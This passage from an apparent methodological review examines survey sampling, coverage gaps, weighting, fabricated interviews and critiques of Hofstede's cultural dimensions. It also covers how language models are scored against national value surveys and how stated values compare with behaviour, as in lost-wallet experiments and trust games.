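Surveys can select larger districts more often and still give every household the same chance of a visit. A district of 10,000 households is ten times as likely to enter the sample as one of 1,000, but if the team visits ten households in each selected district, each household in the larger one is ten times less likely to be visited. Adults' chances still differ because the team interviews only one adult per household. If the team visits, an adult who lives alone is always chosen, while one who lives with three other adults is chosen one time in four. Analysts correct for this with a design weight, which here counts the second person's answers four times as heavily.

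In practice, the selection rules favour people who are at home. *How Worried Should We Be?* (Castorena, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Venezuelan survey in which interviewers started at the north-east corner of each block, skipped one house after every completed interview and stopped after six interviews, filling quotas for age and sex. A man who works far from home is unlikely to be included in such a survey, and the quotas hide his absence because a neighbour of the same age and sex takes his place.

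One check on this last step uses households made up of one man and one woman, where interviewers who follow the rules should question the woman about half the time. Jabkowski, Cichocki and Kołczyńska (2023), in *Multi-Project Assessments of Sample Quality in Cross-National Surveys*, applied this check to 1,125 European surveys from 2002 to 2016 and found no significant bias in about 75% of them. This is a fairly good result, but the check can't show whether a survey team skipped a whole region.

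### Places and people left out

In the 2000s Pew interviewed only in Cairo and extrapolated the results to all of Egypt, according to a 2005 review that Glas and Kostenko cite. Survey teams in Egypt now work from a 2017 census and cover far more of it.

The polling company Gallup, which surveys most of the world's countries, is unusually explicit about whom it misses. The examples in the table below come from Gallup's *Country Data Set Details*, and the percentages are approximate shares of the population.

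| Country | Left out in 2005–06 | Left out in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | Rural areas, 15% | Nobody listed |
| Saudi Arabia | Non-Arab residents, nearly half of adults | People who can't do the interview in Arabic, English, Hindi or Urdu |
| Madagascar | Unsafe or unreachable regions, 35% | Unsafe or unreachable regions, 17% |
| Uganda | The north, because of rebels, 10% | Three northern districts, 2% or less |
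| Chad | The east, because of conflict, 20% | Seven regions, two districts and tiny villages, 23% |
| Mali | The north, because of war, 5% | Four regions and tiny villages, 23% |
| Burkina Faso | Nobody listed | Insecure communities, 18% |

The early Cuban sample came only from Havana and Santiago, home to about a third of Cubans. Coverage has improved considerably in peaceful countries and worsened across the Sahel. The largest exclusion listed for 2024 is Ethiopia's, at 30%. Many of the newer gaps come from deliberately excluding rural areas. In Ivory Coast, for example, Gallup dropped every sampling unit with fewer than 100 inhabitants, which excluded 9% of the population.

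Samples can also overrepresent educated people. In Chad, Senegal and Uganda, more of Gallup's early respondents reported finishing secondary school than population figures implied. Gallup suggests possible reasons, including faulty selection of respondents within households, people overstating their schooling and outdated statistics.

The World Values Survey now requires its samples to cover at least 95% of a country's people, according to WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey*. If Gallup's figures reflect where interviewers can safely go, no team could currently meet that standard in Mali or Chad. The standard excludes migrant workers who have spent less than 24 months in the country.

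Practice was looser in wave 6, when the WVS held no interviews in 18 of Tunisia's 24 provinces, 10 of Iraq's 19 and 7 of Morocco's 16, by Glas and Kostenko's count. In wave 7, the number of provinces without interviews fell to zero in Tunisia and two in Iraq, but rose from zero to three of nine in Lebanon. Leaving out provinces isn't necessarily a flaw, because randomly chosen provinces can represent the others, but six are too few to represent all 24 in Tunisia well.

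### When an urban tilt matters

A sample with too many city dwellers gives a wrong average only if city dwellers answer differently:

error in the average = (urban share of sample − urban share of population) × (urban average − rural average)

*Progressive cities* (Luca, Terrero-Davila et al., 2023) compared urban and rural attitudes to immigration, gender rights and family life in 66 countries. City dwellers were more progressive, but only at higher levels of economic development. *What is the geography of trust?* (McKay, Jennings and Stoker, 2023) used wave 7 data from 34 countries and found that rural people in the least developed ones trusted political institutions more than city dwellers did, by about 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 3. There was no clear gap in the most developed countries.

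Suppose a poor country is half urban, but its sample is 80% urban. If political trust is 0.21 points lower in cities than in the countryside, the survey understates trust by 0.3 × 0.21, or only about 0.06 points. The same tilt should hardly affect answers to moral questions there. It would distort them more in a fairly prosperous country like Chile, whose 2006 sample left out the countryside. If 60% of city dwellers and 40% of rural people accepted divorce, a tilt of 30 percentage points would overstate acceptance by six points.

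These averages are for ordinary villages, so they are a poor guide to regions that pollsters avoid because of fighting. People there may well have unusual views of the government, the army and their neighbours.

It is also hard to tell how large the tilt is. McKay and colleagues classified respondents as urban or rural by matching their coordinates to satellite-based population maps. Across countries, the rural share of the WVS sample correlated at only 0.38 with official urbanisation data, and at 0.14 when they used the interviewers' labels. Part of the mismatch must come from differing definitions of "rural", since the map-based classifications and the interviewers' labels differed for one respondent in four. But samples that closely mirrored their countries should still have produced a higher correlation.

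### What weighting can repair

Besides design weights, analysts use post-stratification weights to bring a sample into line with official statistics:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

The wave 8 sample for Indonesia contains 1,370 women and 928 men. If the adult population is half female, each man's answer should count 1.24 times and each woman's 0.84 times. This weighting makes the results less precise, and *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) explains how to calculate the loss. The measure, called the design effect, is the sum across groups of the squared population share divided by the sample share. For Indonesia it is 0.5² / 0.404 + 0.5² / 0.596 = 1.04, so the loss is trivial, and the 2,298 interviews are about as precise as 2,210 from a balanced sample.

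A severe imbalance reduces the effective sample size much more. If rural people are 60% of a country but only 100 of 1,000 respondents, each of them needs a weight of 6. The design effect is then 0.6² / 0.1 + 0.4² / 0.9 = 3.8, so the 1,000 interviews are about as precise as 265 equally weighted ones. The weighted average is correct only if those 100 people resemble the rest of the rural population. If interviewers found them in villages along the main road, weighting amplifies the views of people in those villages.

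No weight can restore a group with no respondents, because there are no answers to multiply. The damage depends on how many people are missing and how different they are:

dissimilarity index between recorded and full distribution = share left out × dissimilarity index between people covered and people left out

The 2024 Ethiopian sample left out 30% of people, so the error on any question can't exceed 0.30. If the people left out differed from everyone else by 0.20, the error would be 0.06. The same difference would produce an error of 0.13 in the early Cuban sample. A developer can calculate the limit from the methodology file, but not the difference, because the people left out weren't surveyed.

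Weighting a sample also requires population figures to match it to. Lebanon held its last census in 1932, so nobody can check a Lebanese sample against a current official count. Many survey files have no weights. Jabkowski and colleagues cite a review of 1,721 national surveys, of which only 1,035 supplied weights, and for 260 of those the documentation didn't make clear what the weights corrected.

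### Two surveys of the same Arab countries

Comparing two surveys of the same population is the most direct way to see how much these problems matter. Glas and Kostenko did this with 16 surveys from the World Values Survey and 16 from the Arab Barometer, a regional project. The surveys cover 11 countries between 2011 and 2019, five of them twice. In most cases the two projects interviewed people in the same year or consecutive years. Both interviewed adults face to face and asked about trust in people generally and in the police. They also asked whether university matters more for boys and whether men make better political leaders.

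On average, 16 to 17% of respondents would have had to change their answer for the two surveys to agree about the police, education or political leadership. The figure for general trust was only 9%, even though the two surveys' wordings differed most on that question. Some of this gap is probably due to the number of answer options. General trust has two and the other questions have four, which gives their distributions more room to differ. Chance explains little of the disagreement between the surveys, because two random samples of 1,200 people would produce a dissimilarity index of about 3% on a four-option question.

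The averages cover a wide range of differences. The surveys differed by more than 20% in Algeria in 2013–14, Kuwait in 2014 and Lebanon in 2013, but by less than 10% in Iraq in 2013 and Lebanon in 2018. The Arab Barometer generally found more trust and more support for gender equality.

Glas and Kostenko then examined how sex, age, education, marital status and employment relate to each attitude. In 65% of the cases they tested, the two surveys gave statistically similar results. In 17%, a scholar's conclusion would have depended on which survey they used. In Iraq in 2013, for instance, single people trusted the police more than others did in one survey and less in the other.

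Differences between the samples were the obvious possible cause of the disagreement, so the researchers weighted the Arab Barometer's respondents to match the WVS's on all five characteristics at once. If the samples had caused the disagreement, weighting should have reduced it. Of 63 dissimilarity indices, 44 barely changed, 12 fell and seven rose. After weighting, conclusions about what drives attitudes diverged more often in nine of the 16 pairs of surveys and less often in only three.

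This is good evidence against the idea that one project simply interviewed too many graduates or too many young men, but it doesn't rule out other sampling problems. The weights did not adjust for region, religion or whether people lived in a town, and they couldn't correct for people missing from both surveys. In Lebanon, where the Arab Barometer's 2013 sample had no Shia respondents from the North, religion may matter more than marital status.

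The choice of fieldwork company doesn't explain the pattern either. Both projects used the same company in Iraq in 2013, where their results were close. They also shared a company in Algeria and in Kuwait, but their results there were far apart. Glas and Kostenko found weak, indirect evidence that socially desirable answers played a part. They say they are somewhat at a loss to explain the pattern, and call on both projects to publish more about their fieldwork, such as whether each interview took place in private.

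### Copied and invented interviews

Interviewers paid per interview can avoid travel by making interviews up, and an office can fill a shortfall by copying completed ones. Kuriakose and Robbins (2015), in *Don't Get Duped*, searched for copies by matching each respondent with the person in the same survey whose answers were most similar. They treated a match on more than 85% of questions as suspicious. Such near duplicates made up over 5% of the interviews in nearly one in five of the more than 1,000 surveys they checked.

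*Can you trust international surveys* (2016), a blog post, reports that the surveys tested for near-duplicate interviews included Pew's Global Attitudes series. Pew Research Center (2016) replied that honest interviews can also have closely matching answers. In a follow-up analysis of 367 datasets, Pew found more near duplicates in larger samples and fewer in questionnaires where more of the questions had five or more answer options.

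A calculation supports Pew's point. Suppose 90% of people give the same answer to each of 100 yes-or-no questions. Two strangers agree on any one question with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so they agree on about 82 questions, and nearly a fifth of pairs exceed the 85% threshold by chance. Almost everyone in a sample of 1,000 would have a "duplicate". A fixed threshold therefore wrongly flags more interviews in countries where people largely think alike.

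Robbins largely accepted that the threshold has limits, writing in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016) that a flagged survey needs investigation but isn't proven fraudulent, and that the threshold doesn't suit every survey. The test still helped one project discover that it had published the wrong data file, and helped the Arab Barometer, which Robbins directs, find a batch of fabricated interviews.

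Exact copies are much rarer and harder to excuse. Slomczynski, Powalko and Krauze (2017), in *Non-unique Records in International Survey Projects*, found 5,893 identical records among 2.3 million respondents, or about 0.3%. They were concentrated in 162 of 1,721 surveys.

Glas and Kostenko applied the 85% test to their 32 Arab surveys. Their table shows six with at least 5% near duplicates:

| Survey | Near duplicates | Interviews |
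|---|---|---|
| Algeria 2013–14, WVS | 19.5% | 237 |
| Egypt 2013, Arab Barometer | 19% | 227 |
| Morocco 2011, WVS | 16% | 191 |
| Kuwait 2014, WVS | 10.2% | 133 |
| Egypt 2013, WVS | 7.4% | 112 |
| Iraq 2013, Arab Barometer | 7.4% | 90 |

The paper's text also includes the WVS's 2018 survey of Egypt, but its table gives only 0.6% near duplicates for that survey. Pew's innocent explanation for near duplicates is hard to accept for the WVS's Algerian survey. The questionnaire doesn't seem to be responsible, because the WVS's Jordanian survey from the same wave had none, and neither does conformity among Algerians, because the Arab Barometer's data from Algeria had only 0.6%. But according to the table, none of the compared surveys from WVS wave 7, which most AI researchers use, exceeded 0.6%.

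Removing the suspect interviews hardly brought the two projects closer together. Of 23 dissimilarity indices in the flagged surveys, eight improved, and only slightly.

In a Venezuelan survey, Castorena and colleagues monitored interviewers with audio recordings, location tracking and photographs. They cancelled more than 650 of 1,500 interviews and replaced them while fieldwork continued. They could then compare 420 fake interviews with real interviews of people of the same sex, age group and district.

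The fabricated answers were plausible. Their averages differed significantly from those of real answers on 11.5% to 48.7% of 113 attitude questions, depending on the statistical correction, and those differences were about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. The fabricated answers also varied less than real ones on 82% of the questions, so a model matched to them would underrepresent dissenting views in a country.

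Fake interviews shift a survey's average by their share of the sample multiplied by the difference between the average fake and real answers. Castorena and colleagues put the usual share at perhaps less than 2 to 5%. With 5% fakes and a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, the average moves by 0.015 standard deviations, which is negligible compared with the effect of a mistranslated question. Fabrication is therefore a poor reason to distrust value surveys in general, but it is a serious problem for particular surveys, such as Algeria's in wave 6. A developer can find most of the worst-affected surveys by running the duplicate test and looking for extreme results.

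### Scores for global representativeness

Hadfield and Konya's recent index measures how closely a survey's respondents match the world's population. It divides both populations into groups by country, sex and age, then subtracts the dissimilarity index between them from one. A score of 1 means that each group makes up the same share of the sample as of the world's population. The WVS averages about 0.20 over its seven waves, which is in the range Hadfield and Konya label "poor". Global Dialogues, an online survey about AI with around 1,000 respondents per wave, averages 0.34.

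The low score mostly reflects which countries took part. For example, if three countries held 60%, 30% and 10% of the world's people, a survey of 1,000 people from each of the two smaller countries and nobody from the largest would score 1 − (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4, even if both national samples were perfectly representative. Real surveys' scores fall in the same way when they include as many people from Uruguay as from Nigeria. Hadfield and Konya compared the regional surveys Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro only with the populations of the countries they cover, and the scores were 0.53 and 0.48.

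Global Dialogues scores higher because it recruits from more countries, but after weighting by country, sex and age, its effective sample size is only about 190 interviews per wave, against about 5,700 for the WVS. A survey can also score high with a poor national sample. One conducted entirely in Cairo could match Egypt's mix of ages and sexes exactly, and only the separate score for urban and rural residence would show that the rest of the country was missing.

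The global score therefore barely matters to a developer who matches a model to one country at a time, but it does matter to anyone who pools the countries into a single "human" distribution, as Liu and colleagues propose. Weighting each country by its population would fix the balance between Uruguay and Nigeria, but the pooled figure would still exclude countries that never took part.

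## Re-examinations of Hofstede's cultural dimensions

Between 1967 and 1973, IBM surveyed its staff around the world, and Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who worked there, turned their answers into scores for whole countries. These are among the most widely used national scores, although they are not based on national samples. His questionnaire is now one of the instruments researchers most often give to language models, alongside the World Values Survey and Pew's surveys, according to *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025).

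### From staff questionnaires to six dimensions

In *The concept of culture*, Hofstede recalls starting with more than 100,000 questionnaires from 40 countries. He first tried to analyse them across individuals, but made progress only when he turned to country averages, which gave him four dimensions. A fifth, long-term orientation, grew out of a Chinese values survey in the 1980s. The published scores for the sixth, indulgence, come from World Values Survey questions on happiness, freedom and leisure.

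The meanings below are shortened from Gerlach and Eriksson's *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (2021). Asseri and Asseri collected the scores in *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) from Hofstede's publications and a separate study of Saudi Arabia by Almutairi, Heller and Yen.

| Dimension | What a high score is said to mean | United States | Saudi Arabia (Hofstede) | Saudi Arabia (Almutairi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
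| Power distance | People with little power accept that it is unequally shared | 40 | 95 | 72 |
| Individualism | People look after themselves and their immediate families | 91 | 25 | 48 |
| Masculinity | Society prizes achievement, assertiveness and material success | 62 | 60 | 43 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Ambiguous situations make people uncomfortable | 46 | 80 | 64 |
| Long-term orientation | Society encourages thrift and education for the future | 26 | 36 | 27 |
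| Indulgence | Society lets people enjoy life and have fun | 68 | 52 | 14 |

The current questionnaire, the Values Survey Module 2013, has four questions for each dimension. The formula for power distance is:

power distance = 35 × (*m*7 − *m*2) + 25 × (*m*20 − *m*23) + *C*

Each *m* is a country's average answer, on a scale from 1 to 5, to the question with that number. Question 7 asks how important it is to have a boss who consults you, and question 2 asks how important it is to have a boss you can respect. For both, 1 means most important. Question 20 asks how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, from never (1) to always (5). Question 23 asks how strongly respondents agree that nobody should have two bosses, with 1 as the strongest agreement. The researcher chooses the constant *C*. If the averages for questions 7, 2, 20 and 23 are 2.0, 1.6, 3.0 and 2.8, the score is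 35 × 0.4 + 25 × 0.2 = 19, plus *C*.

The large weights magnify small differences. If answers to each question have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated across questions, a sample of 50 people, the size the manual recommends, gives a standard error of about 8.6 points, or a margin of error of about 17.

According to the manual, the scores also describe countries, not individuals, and can be compared only between samples that match on everything except nationality. New scores can't be compared with the published ones. Hofstede applied this rule in 2013 to two researchers who had given an earlier version of the questionnaire to 329 students in the United Arab Emirates and were surprised that their results didn't match his Arab scores. He replied that the two sets of scores weren't comparable and that only a match would have been surprising. He wrote that new samples usually reproduce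 the differences between countries but can't be expected to reproduce the scores.

### McSweeney's objections and Hofstede's replies

In a 2002 journal article, the management scholar Brendan McSweeney attacked Hofstede's whole scheme of cultural dimensions as "a triumph of faith" and "a failure of analysis". Hofstede (2002) replied in the same journal with *Dimensions do not exist*.

McSweeney objected that the employees of one company can't represent a nation. Hofstede replied that he had measured differences between nations, which requires only well-matched samples, and that IBM's were unusually well matched. This is a good reply if IBM recruited from a similar slice of society everywhere, but it probably didn't, since an office job at an American computer company was much rarer in Pakistan than in Sweden. Some samples were also tiny. By Hofstede's account, the scores for the Arabic-speaking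 region rest on 141 people from seven countries.

A second objection was that a questionnaire can't reveal a national culture. Hofstede agreed that surveys shouldn't be the only method, but pointed out that McSweeney's criticism, if correct, would apply to everyone who draws conclusions from average answers, including Schwartz. That is true, but it doesn't show that the averages are sound. He had better evidence on translation. In the early 1970s he gave 17 questions in English to 362 managers from about 30 countries at a business school in Lausanne. The main differences between countries reappeared, so translation can't have created them. With about 12 managers per country, though, the survey could detect only big differences.

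Hofstede answered the complaint that the data were old by saying that the dimensions have centuries-old roots, that he had kept only questions with stable results across two IBM surveys, and that replications showed no loss of validity. A meta-analysis that Taras, Steel and Kirkman published ten years later partly supports him. According to Gerlach and Eriksson, it found that replications matched the original scores fairly well, but that the match had weakened over time. They add that studies that failed to match may have been harder to publish.

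McSweeney also accused Hofstede of treating national culture as the sole cause of what people do. Hofstede denied this and wrote that dimensions are constructs and don't exist, and that researchers should drop them once they stop explaining and predicting behaviour.

Hofstede's main evidence in his reply to McSweeney was a list of more than 400 significant correlations between his scores and outside data, such as national wealth and income inequality. He said McSweeney had ignored them. Welzel and Inglehart defend their own index the same way, and the defence has the same weakness, because a bias that follows national wealth would also produce such correlations. The number of significant correlations is also hard to judge without knowing how many the researchers tried. In *How Not to Do Cross Cultural Analysis*, McSweeney (2010) later checked one of Hofstede's showcase examples against other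 evidence and found that it had no predictive power. Hofstede also admitted in his reply that different replications confirm different dimensions.

### Do the questions hold together?

Gerlach and Eriksson tested three of the six scales on 22,863 people, about four-fifths of them students, in 57 countries. They first used Cronbach's alpha to check whether countries that score high on one question of a scale also score high on the others. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.70. The middle column below is calculated from their alphas.

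| Scale | Alpha across countries | Average correlation between its four questions | Correlation with Hofstede's published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The alpha for power distance was 0.84 in the original IBM data, but in the new data its questions tend, if anything, to correlate negatively with each other.

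Even if the scales are formative, so that their questions needn't correlate, the totals should agree with the published scores, and they hardly do. The arbitrary constants don't explain this, because adding the same number to every country's score leaves a correlation unchanged. The student sample doesn't seem to explain it either. When Gerlach and Eriksson measured a different construct, autonomy values, in the same samples, the country averages correlated at 0.65 with those of the World Values Survey. Restricting the analysis to young female students, which made the samples more closely matched, raised the alphas only to between −0.34 and 0.37.

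Only one of the four power distance questions, about having two bosses, resembles a question in the IBM survey. It correlates with the published scores at 0.54, while the other three correlate at between −0.11 and 0.14. The problem seems to be that successive revisions replaced the questions that produced the scores but kept the dimension's name. Students also have little experience of bosses, which may have weakened the work questions somewhat.

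### How much of the variation is national

Even a good country score may describe few of the people in the country. McSweeney (2013), citing Hofstede's own book, reports that nationality accounts for 4.2% of the variance in individual answers. A meta-analysis of 558 studies by Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) attributed more of the variation in Hofstede-type values to nationality, but still found that about 80% of it was within countries. The gap between the two estimates may partly reflect random error, which accounts for a larger share of the variance in a single answer than in a scale that combines several.

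Suppose one country is a standard deviation above the average country on some value, and another is a standard deviation below it. If values follow a bell curve and nationality explains 20% of the variance, a random person from the first country scores higher than a random person from the second 76% of the time. If nationality explains only 4.2%, this falls to 62%, compared with 50% by chance.

Hofstede could fairly answer that he never meant to describe individuals, and that national averages can differ reliably even when people within each country vary widely. But AI researchers often tell a model to answer as "a person from Saudi Arabia" and then judge the reply by the national score, even though a randomly chosen Saudi's answer could easily be far from that score.

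### Revised versions of the scheme

Some researchers who built on Hofstede's scheme have discarded parts of it. Michael Minkov, who wrote the 2013 manual with Hofstede, retested the model with Anneli Kaasa. Gerlach and Eriksson report that masculinity and uncertainty avoidance failed to replicate across the 47 countries tested. Minkov's revised model keeps two dimensions, individualism and a reworked version of long-term orientation. In 2018 Sjoerd Beugelsdijk and Christian Welzel merged Hofstede's scheme with Inglehart's into three dimensions: individualism against collectivism, duty against joy, and distrust against trust. They built these from World Values Survey and European Values Study questions, so the problems of those surveys also affect their scores.

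Both revisions keep individualism, but its scores have changed. The Culture Factor, a consultancy that publishes country scores based on Hofstede's work, revised its scores for individualism and long-term orientation in October 2023. It explains in its *Frequently asked questions* that its scores differ from Hofstede's originals because they reflect newer research and changes in culture. Studies may therefore evaluate models against different figures for the same country, depending on whether they use the original or revised scores.

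### Scoring language models on the dimensions

AI studies usually follow three steps, each of which can introduce error: they put the module's 24 questions to a model, apply the six formulas, and measure how far the results are from a country's published scores. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) did this with eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and added up the six absolute differences. *CulFiT* (2025) used a similar distance to evaluate a model trained for cultural awareness.

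Several survey questions concern the respondent's job, mood or body. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that models often don't answer questions about their health directly, and they describe another team that filled such gaps with a neutral 3. This matters because the health question has a weight of 40 in the formula for uncertainty avoidance, so one step on its scale moves the score by 40 points, more than the 34-point gap between the United States and Saudi Arabia. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) got around refusals by asking how the average person feels, but that asks for a belief about other people, whereas the human respondents described themselves.

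Repeated runs of a language model are also a poor substitute for a sample of people. *The American Ghost in the Machine* ran Hofstede's questionnaire 50 times for each combination of model and prompt, citing the manual's recommended sample size, and treated the 56 combinations as 56 populations. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* used 20 runs. The manual recommends a sample size because people differ, but runs of one model mostly repeat one set of answers. More runs therefore narrow the margin of error without adding respondents. Other studies do not repeat the questions. Libovický's review lists one, a Hofstede-based comparison of ten models across 20 countries that took only each model's most probable output.

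The constant causes the most serious problem. If a model's answers give the 19 points of the worked example, a constant of 21 brings its power distance score to 40, the same as the United States, while a constant of 76 brings it to 95, the same as Saudi Arabia. Hofstede's publications don't report the constants behind the country scores, and Bulté and Rigouts Terryn conclude that absolute scores can't be compared. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) uses the constant to move scores into a desired range and then normalises them to run from 0 to 100, which gives both sets of scores the same range but doesn't recover the missing constants. Some published scores also fall outside that range. Greece has a score of 112 in the *Dimension data matrix*, Hofstede's official file, which also comes in a trimmed version for researchers who don't want such scores.

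Simple errors are hard to notice in a procedure like this. *CulFiT* lists one weight in the masculinity formula as 25 in its appendix, where Asseri and Asseri give 35. If the study used 25 to calculate its scores, a difference of one scale step between the two questions that the weight applies to would make the result wrong by ten points.

The last step compares the result with a published score, but Saudi Arabia has at least two sets of published scores. The two sets differ by a total of 126 points across the six dimensions, while Hofstede's Saudi and American profiles differ by 183. Different constants may explain part of the 126 points, but a distance score doesn't separate that part from a difference in values.

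### Comparing differences and rankings

Asseri and Asseri avoid the constants by never comparing a model with a country directly. They gave the module to JEV, a TypeSafe AI model that returns a probability for each answer option and writes no text. They prompted it to answer as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas, matched on age and gender, then compared the gap between the two groups with the gap between the two countries' published scores. Any constant appears in both profiles, so subtracting one from the other cancels it.

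In English, JEV's answers shifted between the American and Saudi personas by 87% of the distance between Hofstede's published scores for the two countries, measured in the direction of the published difference. The answers also shifted in other directions, so the error across all dimensions was still 62% of the size of the published difference. The largest error was on long-term orientation, where JEV scored the Saudi personas 33 points below the American ones, while Hofstede scores Saudi Arabia 10 points above the United States. Measured against Almutairi's Saudi scores, JEV's answers shifted by 104% of the distance, so whether JEV understates or slightly overstates the national difference depends on which Saudi scores are right.

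The 87% fell to 62% when the questions were in Arabic. A further experiment linked the drop mainly to the wording of the questions and hardly at all to the language of the persona description. Asseri and Asseri had only one Arabic translation, so they can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the translator's choices. The official *VSM 2013* page says it posts user-submitted translations "without quality control".

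A still more modest test checks only whether a model puts countries in the right order. Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used it in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* because they lacked the constants. JEV ordered Saudi Arabia and the United States as Hofstede does on four of the six dimensions. One of the two misses was on masculinity, but it means very little because the published scores are only two points apart.

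Rankings are also what has held up best among people. According to the 2012 meta-analysis, studies with early versions of the module produced test-retest correlations of 0.61 to 0.75. For scores that follow a bell curve, a correlation *r* between two instruments implies that they agree on the order of this share of country pairs:

share in the same order = ½ + arcsin(*r*) / π

The early versions would then agree on 71 to 77% of pairs. The correlations that Gerlach and Eriksson found for the 2013 module imply 55 to 59%, not much better than guessing. Agreement is higher for pairs that are far apart, so the contrast between the United States and Saudi Arabia on individualism is fairly reliable. The published gap is 66 points with Hofstede's Saudi profile and 43 with Almutairi's. A developer could reasonably worry about a model that reversed the order of the two countries, but has no good reason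 to prefer a model within five points of either figure to one that misses by 20.

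## Comparisons of stated values with behaviour

Hofstede defended his scores, and Welzel and Inglehart their index, by pointing to the outcomes they predict. Those outcomes were mostly things like national wealth rather than anything respondents do. Comparing people's answers with their conduct is a more direct check.

Records of behaviour can show whether people describe their conduct accurately, but not whether conduct or considered opinion is the better guide to what they value. A smoker who says she doesn't smoke has misreported her conduct, but one who says she wishes she didn't may be telling the truth about her values even though she still smokes.

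### Religious attendance

Many people misreport how often they attend religious services, even though the question leaves little room for comparison with compatriots. In *What the Polls Don't Show* (1993), Kirk Hadaway, Penny Marler and Mark Chaves compared a poll in an Ohio county with attendance at its churches. About 36% of Protestants said they had gone in the past week, but only about 20% had. Devin Pope's *Religious Worship Attendance in America* (2023) used location data from about two million phones and found that 5% of Americans attended weekly, while about 22% say in surveys that they do. People who leave their phones at home are unlikely to account for a fourfold gap.

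In *Exceptional Behavior or Exceptional Identity?*, Philip Brenner (2011) compared survey answers about church attendance with time diaries, in which people list what they did on a given day without being prompted about religion. The two differed widely in the United States and Canada but much less in European countries. Targets based on survey answers therefore exaggerate how much more often Americans go to church than Europeans do.

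Brenner argues that people who see themselves as churchgoers answer questions about attendance according to that identity instead of what they did that week. If he is right, a false report of behaviour can still be good evidence of a value. A developer who wants a model to give accurate figures for American church attendance should use attendance counts, but the survey may better indicate how many Americans think they ought to attend.

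### Lost wallets in 40 countries

For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had research assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, post offices, museums and public offices in 355 cities. Each wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with a local man's name and e-mail address. Some also held money worth $13.45, adjusted for local prices. The assistant told an employee that he had found the wallet around the corner, asked them to take care of it, and left. The researchers recorded whether anyone e-mailed the owner within 100 days.

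Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. National rates ranged from 14% in China to 76% in Switzerland, according to Scientific American. The researchers also asked 299 people to predict the American results. Only 18% expected reporting to rise with the sum, and the average forecast fell from 73% for a wallet without money to 55% for one holding about $94. Among 279 academic economists, 29% expected a rise. In the three countries where the researchers tested the larger sum, the actual rate rose from 46% to 72%.

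In *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?*, Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues then compared these rates with national survey answers. The last column shows how many percentage points the reporting rate rises when a country scores one standard deviation higher on the survey measure.

| Survey measure | Source | Rise in reporting |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger would return a lost item | World Risk Poll | 10.7 |
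| Children should learn tolerance and respect | WVS and EVS | 10.2 |
| Most people can be trusted | Mostly WVS and EVS | 9.5 |
| Universal moral values over communal ones | Online volunteers | 6.8 |
| Benefit fraud, fare-dodging and bribes are unjustifiable | WVS and EVS | 6.4 |
| Trust, reciprocity and altruism | Global Preferences Survey | Not clearly different from 0 |

This is among the best evidence in favour of the value surveys. The trust question is one of the ten behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, and it predicts whether a lost wallet is returned almost as well as a question about lost property. The result also held when the researchers used only the answers of employed people in larger cities, who more closely resemble the front-desk staff.

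The two best WVS measures ask people to choose between alternatives or pick from a list, while the civic-norms questions use ten-point scales. This fits the evidence on response styles, although six rows are too few to establish a rule. It may also matter that the trust question is about other people. To rate her own altruism, a respondent has to compare herself with her compatriots, while the trust question asks her to describe them directly.

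National wealth could account for much of the link between trust and wallet reporting. Tannenbaum and colleagues' published regression coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.60 across 39 countries, which drops to about 0.22 when GDP per head is held constant. With 39 countries, a correlation of 0.22 could be due to chance. But this adjustment may go too far, because if honesty helps to make countries rich, removing the effect of wealth also removes part of the real link.

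### What an e-mail measures

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) challenged the Chinese result by repeating the experiment in China and also checking whether the wallets could be recovered. E-mails were about as rare as before, but about 78% of the wallets were recovered. The researchers argued that people in collectivist cultures tend to keep a wallet safe for its owner instead of making contact, and reported that recovery was more common in the more collectivist provinces.

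The second claim has not held up. In their reply, *Additional Details for “A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures”*, Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn point out that the regression included both a collectivism score and a separate indicator for each city. The indicators already contain all the information in the score, so the score's coefficient was meaningless and changed sign depending on which city was the baseline. None of the 4,400 corrected versions the researchers ran showed a significant link. They also found that money was missing from 13% of the recovered wallets whose holders had not e-mailed, compared with 5% of those whose holders had, although that difference could be due to chance.

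The high recovery rate still holds, but so does a more practical doubt about using e-mails to measure honesty. In *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms*, Hung, Yiu and colleagues report experiments in which Chinese participants were more likely to put a contact for the messaging service WeChat on a lost item than an e-mail address. If people seldom e-mail strangers, a low rate of e-mails is weaker evidence about their honesty. A behavioural test can therefore have the same fault as a mistranslated question, because the same act doesn't mean the same thing everywhere.

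### Trust games and validated questions

Economists often measure trust with a game. One player receives money and may send any part of it to an anonymous second player. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, often by three, and the second player decides how much to send back. The share the first player sends is the measure of trust.

In *Measures of interpersonal trust*, Carlin, Love and Smith (2017) compared play in the trust game with answers to the WVS trust question. The correlation was only 0.11 among 2,375 people in seven countries, and 0.29 (p = 0.08) across the averages of 36 countries. *Trusting the trust game* also found that play predicts survey answers, in a representative British sample of 1,052 people.

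Part of the weakness comes from random error, since neither measure agrees well even with itself. When people in Spain answered the question or played the game again months later, each measure correlated with its earlier result at between 0.4 and 0.5. The standard correction is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of question × reliability of game)

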